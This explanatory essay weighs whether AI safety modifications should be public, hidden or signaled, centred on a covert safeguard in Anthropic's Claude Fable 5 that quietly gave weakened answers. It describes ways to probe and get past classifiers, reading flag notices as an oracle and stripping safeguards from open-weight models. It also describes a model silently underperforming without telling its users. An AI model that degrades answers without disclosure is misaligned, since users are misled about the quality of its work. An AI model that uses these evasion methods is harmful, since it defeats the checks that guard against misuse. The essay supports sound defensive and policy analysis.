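# Should AI safety modifications be visible, hidden or deliberately signaled?

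## Safety modifications and who might notice them

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model that gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic did not notify users when this happened. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the company apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

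The dispute was one instance of a wider question about whether safety modifications should be visible. A *safety modification* is any change a developer makes to an AI model, or to the system around it, to prevent harmful use or behavior. Outsiders can sometimes tell that a developer has made one, but it is not obvious whether it is safer if they can. An attacker who knows about a defense can study it and look for a way around it, though the same knowledge may deter another attacker. A customer who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on bad work.

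### The main kinds of modification

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some safety modifications change the weights, while others leave them alone and add software around them. This difference largely determines who can see a modification.

In *data filtering*, developers leave dangerous material, such as some virology papers, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviors. It is also hard to do well because the datasets are huge, filters make errors, and whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Its appeal is that it can withstand later retraining.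 *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering held up through as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of retraining on the missing material, as measured by test questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge.

*Refusal training* changes what the model does with its knowledge by teaching it to decline harmful requests. Developers rely mainly on ratings from human reviewers and on adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and then train it to handle them. Adversarial training needs specific examples of failure, so developers are always catching up. Bengio and colleagues cite one initiative that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

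*Unlearning* goes after the knowledge itself, but late: developers take a finished model and train it further to remove particular material. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, state the aim as removing specific undesirable knowledge while keeping up performance on standard tasks. As a formula, Chen and colleagues look for the weights θ that minimize

ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

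where D_f is the material to forget and D_r is ordinary material to retain. The first term rewards the model for losing its grip on D_f, the second penalizes it for getting worse at everything else, and λ sets how much the second counts. "Removal" is a generous word for the result. Bengio and colleagues describe these methods as suppressing harmful capabilities, and warn that current algorithms can be fragile and can have unintended effects on other abilities.

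A *safeguard classifier* is a separate program that flags risky requests or answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier screens the user's request and another screens the answer as the model produces it. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from written principles about permitted and harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later design that judges each answer in the context of the conversation and adds probes that read the model's internal activity. It runs a more computationally intensive check only on content that a lighter check has flagged.

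Classifiers can miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones (*false positives*), and developers can choose which error they prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company set the cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get past.

When a classifier flags a request, the system can block it or use *fallback*, which passes the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5, describes both. In the app, flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. This is *visible fallback*. For programmers with direct access, the system blocks flagged requests by default and gives the reason, but they can opt in to fallback. A *silent safeguard* changes or weakens the answer without giving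 the user any sign of it.

### What an outsider can observe

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and examine and alter its weights. An outsider can record the model's internal activity on any input, run it as often as they like without the developer seeing, and compare it with an earlier version if the developer released one. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Classifiers that run on the developer's servers are not part of the download, so an open-weight release relies on changes to the weights made through training-data filtering, refusal training and unlearning.

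A customer of a paid interface sees much less. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), customers usually have no access to the weights and get only limited extra data, such as the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, states that the interface never returns Fable 5's raw reasoning, but does return an explicit refusal marker and the name of the classifier that declined the request. Customers have to take much of this on trust, because a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and treat them differently from real ones, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out.

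Still, *KBF* (2026) presents a method that identifies a model from its text answers alone, by finding where its knowledge runs out. The method detected all 155 commercially relevant substitutions of one model for another, across 16 services, with no false alarms in 16 controls. But these substitutions replaced the whole model. A safeguard that acts only on a rare kind of request would be much harder to detect, because it would leave the answers to most test questions unchanged.

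Professional evaluators distinguish three levels of access to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as sending requests and reading answers; grey-box access as seeing some of the internals, such as token probabilities or the verdicts of safety filters; and white-box access as seeing and changing the internals in full. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead defines grey-box access around a business customer's logs and settings. It describes the typical white-box investigator as the model's owner and the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong.

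### Detectability and disclosure

A safety modification is detectable, given a certain kind of access to the model, if it leaves a *trace*, a measurable difference in outputs or internal activity. The developer chooses whether to disclose the modification, but that choice doesn't determine whether others can detect it. Outsiders can detect unlearning even if the developer keeps quiet about it, and Chen and colleagues did so with over 90% accuracy. A developer can also announce that it filtered its training data, but its customers may have no way to check.

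Disclosure also comes in levels.

| Level | What the outsider learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That the developer modified the model for safety | "This model has safeguards" |
| Kind | Which type of modification, on which topics | Classifiers cover biology and cybersecurity |
| Working | Design, thresholds, training data, error rates | The score at which a filter blocks a request |
| Action | Whether a safeguard acted on this request | A notice that a weaker model answered |

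These kinds of disclosure have no fixed order. A developer can reveal that a safeguard acted on a request without explaining how it works, as with visible fallback. For the original silent safeguard in Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed the safeguard's existence and kind in the system card and withheld only whether it had acted on a given request.

Developers also do not fully control what each level reveals. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that an outsider may be able to infer which topics a developer removed, and so learn the kind of modification, even when nobody can retrieve the removed knowledge.

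Charnock and colleagues similarly sort what a company might tell its outside evaluators into three levels. Minimal disclosure lists the company's safety measures, the types of incident it tracks and the vulnerabilities it knows of. Substantial disclosure adds filter thresholds, performance figures and the architecture of the refusal logic. Comprehensive disclosure provides the classifiers themselves and the safety training data, including its attack prompts. Charnock and colleagues warn that a leak at this level could help adversaries develop more effective attacks.

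### Who is looking

It matters which outsiders learn about a safety modification. *Casual misusers* try a harmful request, perhaps with a trick they found online, and many give up when it fails. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards even from models with open weights. *Determined attackers* have time and money, read the technical literature, and use *probing*, which means sending many requests to learn what a defense blocks and what it lets through.

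*Rival developers* might want to copy the safeguard, or the training methods that a full description would expose, even if they have no wish to misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

*Honest users* mostly want to know whether they are getting the model's best answer. A scientist who unknowingly gets results from a weaker model may draw wrong conclusions. *Auditors* need to know whether the safeguards work, but they often lack the access and time to find out. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access is still at the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

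*Governments* can be both testers of safety modifications and potential attackers. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic has promised to share new ones with government partners for independent testing. Anthropic also names a well-resourced state as the kind of attacker that might steal the weights. A developer can therefore tell one government a great deal and the public very little, but it then has to worry about leaks.

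### Open, hidden, signaled or decoy

A developer has four broad choices about a safety modification. It can be *open* and publicly describe the modification accurately. It can keep the modification *hidden*. It can *signal* by showing attackers a display, such as a notice that the system has detected and logged a forbidden request. The display need not explain anything. Or it can use a *decoy*, something false such as a plausible but useless answer, to waste attackers' effort or mislead them. Developers can combine these choices, for example by announcing a filter but keeping its threshold secret.

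Researchers who study animal behavior distinguish cues from signals, which clarifies the difference between leaking information and sending it. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) defines a *signal* as an act or structure that affects the behavior of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. A *cue* also draws a response but did not evolve to do so. Smit's example is a predator's height, which may alarm other animals although selection did not favor height for that purpose. *The Indexical Voice* describes cues more briefly as information given off and signals as information given.

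In AI models, signals are designed rather than evolved. A statistical trace of unlearning is a cue, because it leaks whether or not the developer wants it to, while a warning notice is a signal. Cues can become signals. Dogs probably first bared their teeth only in preparation for biting, but opponents who noticed could get away, and selection on both parties turned the habit into a threat display. Similarly, a developer who learns that attackers give up when they recognize a certain style of refusal could start showing it on purpose, and a developer with no real defense could do the same. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014) note in *From Cues to Signals* that when a warning is highly beneficial, another species often evolves to mimic the poisonous one.

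### The attacker's decision

Comparing the four choices takes some account of what attackers do with the information they get. A simple rule is that an attacker attacks if

p × V > c

where p is the attacker's believed chance of success, V is the value of the prize and c is the cost of trying, including time, money and the risk of losing an account or going to prison. The rule assumes somebody who weighs expected gain against cost, which is a stretch for a person acting out of curiosity or rage. Its main use is to keep three effects apart. Since p is a belief, a warning can change behavior with no change at all to the defense, and a bluff works as well as the truth until someone tests it.

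The modifications affect different variables. Filtering and unlearning mostly lower V, the attacker's prize, because a breached model then provides less. Classifiers raise c, the attacker's cost. Anthropic describes those on Fable 5 as making successful bypasses very costly to produce. The company's proposed scale for rating such bypasses makes a similar distinction. Two of its criteria, how much capability a bypass unlocks and for how many tasks, concern the prize. The other two, how much effort an attack takes and how easily someone can obtain the technique, concern the cost. The scale counts only capability beyond what existing tools already offer, and V should too. An attacker who can get equal help from an unprotected model has little reason to attack the protected one, and may use the unprotected one instead (*displacement*).

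In an invented example, a prize is worth $10,000 and an attack costs $2,500, much of it spent on working out what the defense is. The developer then publishes a full description of its classifier, with a prominent warning about how well it performs. The description cuts the cost of an attack to $1,500. The warning lowers p, the attacker's estimated chance of success, by an amount that depends on the reader. A novice who had assumed there was little defense lowers their estimate sharply, while an expert who had expected a classifier hardly changes theirs.

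| Attacker | When | p | p × V | c | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Before | 0.30 | $3,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| Novice | After | 0.10 | $1,000 | $1,500 | No |
| Expert | Before | 0.20 | $2,000 | $2,500 | No |
| Expert | After | 0.18 | $1,800 | $1,500 | Yes |

The same announcement deters the novice and invites the expert. An attacker breaks even when p, their estimated chance of success, equals c/V, the cost of an attack divided by the value of success. Publication lowered that threshold from 0.25 to 0.15, and only the novice's estimate fell below it. The example may overstate the benefit of disclosure, because knowing the design might also raise the expert's p. It may also understate the benefit, because a novice who cannot use the description would see little fall in cost.

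If the developer had issued the warning but kept the design secret, the cost would have stayed at $2,500 and neither of them would have attacked. This assumes that a warning without details is as believable as a detailed one, which may well not be true.

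## The case for openness

In the invented example above, a secret design deterred both attackers because working it out would have cost them an extra $1,000. Advocates of openness warn defenders not to rely on that extra cost. Their advice comes from military cryptography and predates computers.

### The enemy knows the system

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military field cipher. The second, now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

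Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, code books and machines, not the key. An army that relies on a secret code book has to hand out copies, and it may lose one in any battle, even if every clerk is honest. He complained that this in effect restricted enciphered messages to commanders-in-chief. He accepted that a few people exchanging letters for a short time could rely on an ingenious trick, but said that an army using one method indefinitely could not. An AI company is more like the army, because its safeguards stay in service for a long time, many employees know how they work, and anyone with an account can test them.

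Kerckhoffs also defended publishing attacks. French experts were recommending ciphers that he thought a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and he blamed this partly on the neglect of codebreaking. He wanted military schools to teach the method openly and did not mind if neighboring countries copied it. Officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer blunders that give away a key.

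The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), put the principle into mathematics. A secrecy system is a family of transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability of being the one in use. The sender picks a key i and turns the message M into the cryptogram

E = TᵢM

Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole family of transformations and the probability of each key, but not which key i the sender picked. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because a sender must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Security engineers shorten it to "the enemy knows the system" and call it *Shannon's maxim*. All the secrecy therefore comes from the enemy's uncertainty about which key the sender picked. A system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy can run the transformation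 backwards.

### Why publish?

The maxim only tells designers to build as if the enemy knew everything. A developer could do that, still keep the design secret, and benefit from any extra work this makes for attackers. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers can learn from computer security's long argument over secrecy. They agree that hiding a well-built system may make its weaknesses harder to find.

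Advocates of openness object to relying on secrecy. A developer who treats it as the main protection gets a false sense of security, because the system seems safe as long as nobody has looked hard at it. Secrecy also keeps out the people who would have found the mistakes. Hall and colleagues say that decades of experience support this, but that much of it survives as folklore, with few written records. The evidence is therefore mostly practitioners' judgment, which deserves weight, but nobody has compared matched secret and open systems.

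Hall and colleagues describe how the US standards agency NIST chooses new cryptographic methods through competitions in several rounds. Every candidate must have a fully public description so that anyone can try to break it. Companies then use the winning methods inside products whose wider design they keep secret. This is a useful precedent for AI because it separates the part that needs outside testing from the rest of the product. Hall and colleagues do not ask anyone to publish every detail either.

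Machine learning researchers reached a similar view after a run of failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed how researchers test defenses against *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to make a model err. Other researchers had quickly shown that most published defenses did not work as claimed. A common mistake was to conclude that a defense worked because existing attacks failed against it. Some defenses only disrupted the mathematical signal that standard attacks follow, which left the model just as vulnerable to attackers who knew about the defense. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell researchers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of it.

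Testing a hidden safety modification only against people who don't know it is there gives little evidence of what will happen once somebody finds out. The developer can brief its own testers without telling the public, but then the quality of the test depends on a small group it picked, and outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result.

Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who noted that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. AI companies often hinder that study. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. A company that describes its classifier in detail but bans the people who test it gets little of the benefit of openness.

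Another argument for openness is public trust. Most people cannot evaluate encryption, but they benefit when specialists can. Hall and colleagues think the same is true of AI, which people increasingly cannot opt out of, and note that the European Union has written parts of a "right to know" into law.

### The lesson of anonymization

Hall and colleagues' main case study is anonymization, the attempt to strip identities from data while keeping it useful. Companies and governments once considered anonymized data acceptable to publish, and they posted census records, film-viewing histories and student data online. From the late 1990s, researchers showed that they could identify people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers.

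Experts had voiced doubts well before then, but organizations changed their practices only after there were working attacks. Researchers then developed *differential privacy*, a mathematical framework for reasoning about how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Organizations became less willing to release sensitive data, and the field gradually accepted that perfect anonymity was probably impossible.

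The case is good evidence that demonstrated attacks correct false confidence faster than warnings do. It is weaker evidence for publishing the details of a defense, because the researchers attacked data that its owners had already put online. The good outcome can also obscure the fact that nobody could take the data back. The people in those files stayed exposed, while everyone else benefited from the lesson. Developers likewise cannot recall an open-weight model if someone later shows that its unlearning was shallow.

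### What plays the part of the key?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows one secret, which users must be able to replace. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe's introduction to an English reprint, notes that people often forget this requirement. Carlini and colleagues turn the principle into two tests for any secret in a machine learning defense. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Random numbers drawn anew for each input pass both tests, but a fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by comparing what the model returned with what it should have returned.

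Few parts of a modified model are both easy to change and hard to discover. A classifier's threshold is easy to change, but each blocked or allowed request reveals something about it. If the threshold can take 1,000 values, identifying it takes about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), and every yes-or-no answer can reveal up to one bit. Shannon found that even a large key can be discovered through use. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, roughly 4 × 10²⁶, yet about 30 letters of intercepted English are usually enough to leave a single solution. Knowing a classifier's threshold is somewhat less useful to an attacker than knowing a cipher's key, because the attacker still has to get a harmful request to score below the threshold.

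The weights of a closed model are harder to extract, but a developer can't undo their theft by replacing them. An army can change a stolen encryption key so that the thief can't read new messages, but if a company retrains a stolen model, the thief still has the old one, which works as well as before.

Unlearning in an open-weight model can't rely on a secret. Every copy carries the same modification, so anyone who learns how to reverse it in one copy can reverse it in all of them. This is close to Shannon's system with one key. Data filtering doesn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows exactly what the developer left out still has to find that material and teach it to the model. Of the main kinds of modification, filtering comes closest to meeting Kerckhoffs's second requirement, at least judging by the retraining tests in *Deep Ignorance*.

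Some researchers have tried to build a key into a neural network. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a defense in which a key selects limits on the network's internal activity. A vendor could sell two versions of a product with different keys, and adversarial examples made for one would not work on the other. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to scramble each image before the classifier sees it. The algorithm is public, and the defender can replace the key by retraining the model.

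A more recent defense, described in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), uses a key to reorder and rescale a network's internal channels, so that attackers have trouble finding the most sensitive ones to tamper with. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but statistics from the deployed network may still reveal roughly which channels belong together. Its developers therefore claim only that the method makes attacks harder, not that it provides cryptographic secrecy.

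All three methods protect a network from tampered inputs or parameters. Keeping a chatbot from giving someone dangerous knowledge is a different problem. Shannon observed that in a cipher, the intended reader differs from the enemy only in knowing the key. But honest users and attackers of a public chatbot have the same kind of account and the same text box, so the safeguard has to tell them apart by what they ask.

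Hall and colleagues identify further differences between AI and older security systems. A cipher's design is separate from the messages that pass through it, whereas a model's behavior depends on its training data, which may be private. Publishing a system's metrics can also make them less useful. If a developer trains a safeguard to maximize a published score, people can learn to satisfy that score without being harmless. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its full details are public. They still lean toward publishing metrics, since a description without them leaves outsiders with a seriously incomplete picture. For metrics, though, their argument relies on the general benefits of transparency rather than on the cipher analogy.

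### Making rivals safer

Openness can also help protect other companies' models. If attackers respond to a company's safeguard by switching to a rival's model, the safeguard has only moved the harm elsewhere. Publishing the method lets the rival adopt it. On this argument, openness can be worthwhile even when it makes the publisher's own model slightly easier to attack.

The best-known precedent is the *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The earliest were little more than locks built into a weapon's controls. Later ones encrypt information the weapon needs to detonate properly. In the early 1960s, during some of the worst years of the Cold War, the United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union. It did so out of self-interest, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been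 a disaster for Americans too, and in a crisis either side might have mistaken an accident for an attack.

The locks on nuclear weapons suit Kerckhoffs's principle well, because someone can understand how a lock works without knowing its code. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought that any country acquiring nuclear weapons, whether India, Pakistan, China or Iran, should get help with the locks.

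American governments did not consistently follow this advice. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, used interviews and archives to compare four cases.

| Recipient | Years | Safety and security technology | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

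Earlier explanations of why countries withhold nuclear safety technology focused on motives. Sharing it can look like approval of the recipient's nuclear weapons, and a country that feels protected against accidents may adopt a riskier posture. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology also matters. A government can share the idea of a simple lock fairly easily, but complex systems depend on *tacit knowledge*, which engineers have trouble writing down, and sharing that takes close technical cooperation. Scientists on both sides need enough trust to teach the method without giving away sensitive details of the weapons.

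Four cases with a single donor cannot settle this. Washington's relations with Moscow, Beijing and Islamabad also differed, and good relations make technical cooperation easier. But good relations don't easily explain the Soviet case, which fits Ding's view that simple methods can pass between enemies.

Applied to AI, Ding's argument suggests that a published paper will be enough to share some methods but not others. A rival could easily copy the idea of checking a model's answers with a second program. Filtering a huge dataset without removing too much or too little takes judgment, and a rival might need help from engineers who have done it. That help could expose training methods that the engineers' company wants to keep secret.

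Different incentives also weaken the analogy. A government wants to control its own weapons, so it has good reason to install the lock, but an AI company may see a rival's safeguard as an expense whose false positives will annoy its customers. The worry about riskier postures still applies, since a company with a borrowed safeguard might feel safe releasing a more dangerous model.

### Flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them

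One objection to openness is that it helps attackers, as it helped the expert in the invented example. Only experiments can determine how large this effect is in practice.

Hall and colleagues answer that the vulnerability is the flaw, not the published attack. Hiding a flawed system does not remove the flaw, and a malicious person may find it anyway. Publication pushes the developer to fix it and teaches others not to repeat it. This is true, but a flaw is less dangerous when one researcher knows about it than when thousands of people do. Their argument therefore requires a way to get the flaw fixed before it becomes widely known.

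Computer security has developed conventions for disclosing flaws. Under *full disclosure*, a researcher publishes everything about an attack immediately. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the researcher first tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Many companies encourage this with *bug bounties*, rewards for reporting flaws. Security researchers still argue about how long the delay should be, but most agree that publication should eventually follow.

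Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance each month of independently discovering a certain flaw. If the researcher who found it stays silent and the developer takes two years to notice, the chance that an attacker finds it in that time is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If the researcher reports it privately and the fix takes three months, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. For a much more obscure flaw, with a 0.1% chance of discovery each month, the figures are about 2.4% and 0.3%. Private reporting lowers the risk in both cases, and publishing the flaw afterwards does little harm if the fix has reached every copy.

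If nobody can fix a flaw, publishing it makes the attack permanently available to everyone, whereas keeping it secret leaves a 71% or a 2.4% chance that someone discovers it over the same two years. The defenders' reply is therefore strong for flaws that attackers would soon find anyway, but weak for obscure flaws that nobody can repair.

A company can update a classifier on its own servers for all users at once, but it cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Hall and colleagues mention AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security, mainly because vulnerabilities in biosecurity are similarly hard to fix. It may also be unclear whom to notify first. If a model turns out to have memorized private records, the developer, the owner of the data and the people described in it all have a claim to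 be told first, and their interests may conflict.

On deliberate misuse, Hall and colleagues point to encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, which the security community defended even though criminals use them. They acknowledge that the parallel is limited. The features of Tor that hide criminals also protect dissidents, but a working method for bypassing a bioweapons safeguard has no such legitimate users, and the main possible benefit of publishing it is a better safeguard.

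## The case for concealment

In June 2026 Anthropic said it had hidden a safeguard because a hidden one "is harder to probe and work around," according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Advocates of openness, by contrast, want outsiders to probe safeguards because probing exposes mistakes.

### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrow

Anthropic explained the concealment more fully in the statement announcing its reversal, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to the statement, a visible safeguard has to withstand probing, and making it robust takes time. The company could target an invisible one more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly and with very few false positives.

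If users see a notice whenever a classifier flags a request, an attacker can reword a forbidden request until the notice stops appearing. thezvi calls such a notice an oracle. The developer can broaden the classifier to catch reworded requests, but it will then also flag the harmless requests that fall within the broader range. If attackers can't tell when a request has been flagged, the developer can keep the classifier narrowly focused on harmful material.

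Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The visible safeguards were much broader, covering biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and *distillation* (training one model on another's answers). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early data, in which more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model. These figures cover different subjects, and one counts traffic while the other counts sessions, so comparing them doesn't show how many false positives hiding a safeguard prevents. Some of the visible false positives were absurd. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

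Much of this breadth was temporary. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier while keeping it visible, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained it. A visible safeguard can therefore become much narrower with work, and concealment probably prevents the most false positives in the first weeks after a release.

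If hidden safeguards work better, biology and cybersecurity seem the most important places to use them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) gives a sympathetic account of the security argument for hiding them, then asks why they aren't used there. Many automated attacks send a long series of requests and use each result to guide the next. The UK's AI Security Institute had found ways past Anthropic's classifiers knowing only whether each request was flagged. An answer that is only somewhat worse gives such an attack much less information. Similarly, a model asked to find security flaws could return only trivial ones, and an attacker would struggle to tell this from an honest failure to find serious ones. Interconnects asked the opposite question, why requests about AI research didn't get a visible classifier as the other topics did.

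Anthropic's statement answers the second question, since invisibility was faster and more precise, but not the first. The company's later account of its biology safeguards suggests a possible answer to the first, although Anthropic doesn't present it as one. A single failure in biology could be catastrophic, so the company wanted a wide safety margin, whereas the main advantage of a silent safeguard is that its margin can be narrow. A weakened answer also still gives some help, which may be acceptable when the aim is to slow a rival developer but not when the subject is a pathogen. Weakened answers can harm honest users too, because a security team told that its code has no serious flaws may release it. thezvi accepts the security argument but still rejects the policy, arguing that people cannot work with a model they suspect of quietly changing its answers.

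### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Computer security specialists held that "there is no security through obscurity," while the military held that "loose lips sink ships." To explain why their advice conflicted, Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
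|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

Supporters of disclosure and supporters of secrecy were each right about their own field. Disclosing a flaw in widely used software alerts many people who need to fix it, and a central authority can't reach all of them privately. An army can tell its own units what they need to know through the chain of command, so publication mostly informs the enemy.

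Swire argues that the more closely each attack resembles a first attack, the more secrecy protects a defense. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who has seen it will walk around it. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how well the hidden defense stops a first attack, how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each, how much they tell one another, and whether the defender can change the defense between attacks.

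An example in Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), shows how these factors interact. A program has twelve paths in, and eleven of them have traps that permanently freeze the attacker's copy. An attacker with one copy has a 1 in 12 chance of success. An attacker with plenty of copies can cross off each path that fails, and gets in after 6.5 tries on average and 12 at most. Twelve attackers who divide up the paths and share their results need only one round.

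Suppose the designer could move the traps at random after every attempt. Nothing learned from one attempt would then help with the next, and the chance of at least one success in twelve tries would fall from 100% to

1 − (11/12)¹² ≈ 65%

That is a real improvement, but after fifty tries the figure is about 99%. Changing a defense makes attackers' knowledge useless, but it doesn't limit how many times they can guess.

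Swire thinks that secrecy suits surveillance even on computer networks, where it works badly for most other defenses. An attacker who falls into a pit discovers it, but may walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. The defender can still give the camera away by acting on what it records. In the First World War, British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain wanted Washington to know, but made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would not suspect its codes had been broken. Similarly, an AI company that bans an account minutes after a forbidden request risks revealing how it monitors users.

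A silent safeguard doesn't alert the attacker, but the attacker still receives an answer they can examine.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

Some security practitioners disliked Swire's analogies. Aitel (2004) objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that anyone who holds a program can run it as often as they want and reset it after each failure. Swire replied that this isn't possible when the program runs on somebody else's system. Aitel granted that web applications were an exception, but called them one of very few. That exception now covers every AI model that a company runs on its own servers, while Aitel's general rule describes open-weight models well.

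| Factor | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a first attack | A weakened answer may pass for the model's best | A model that has undergone unlearning may seem merely ignorant |
| Number of attacks | Each one costs money and leaves a record | Unlimited and private |
| Learning | From answers, plus any notices | From answers, weights and internal activity |
| Sharing | Attackers pass on wording that may soon stop working | Attackers can pass on a copy with the safeguard removed |
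| Changing the defense | The developer can update it for everyone | The developer can change only later releases |

Secrecy has a reasonable chance of helping with hosted models. Anthropic, for instance, required Fable 5's users to let it keep their data for 30 days, which gives the company time to notice a pattern in an account's requests.

Learning is the most disputed of the five factors. Under *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, one commenter predicted that a Chinese lab would recognize weakened answers within a few hours and then treat them exactly like refusals. Another doubted this, since a lab that had never seen the full model's work on such tasks would have little to compare them with. If the full model produced outstanding work only occasionally, an attacker would also need many more requests to notice its absence, and might attract attention by sending them. The first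 commenter answered that honest users would repeat their requests too, so the attacker's would not stand out. No one offered measurements, and the answer probably depends on the task, since a weakened result is easier to recognize on a problem with a numerical score than in general advice.

There is better evidence on how attacks spread, and it partly favors secrecy. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow instructions written by somebody else and don't know what to do if a step fails. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full and limited disclosure of software flaws. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. The study concerned flaws, which are more directly useful to an attacker than a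 description of a defense, but it suggests that keeping details from less skilled attackers delays attacks. Open-weight models largely remove that benefit, because once a skilled person has stripped out the safeguard, they can share the altered model, and the people who download it have no difficult instructions to follow.

Hosted models also suit Swire's advice to keep changing the defense. He suggested that companies might ship software in "five or fifty or five million separate versions", so that an attack on one would not necessarily work on another. A company could vary a hosted model's safeguards between users or from week to week, but it would have to test more versions and its customers would get less consistent answers. Varying an open-weight model could also stop one attack from working on every copy, but each person could still study their own copy for as long as they wanted.

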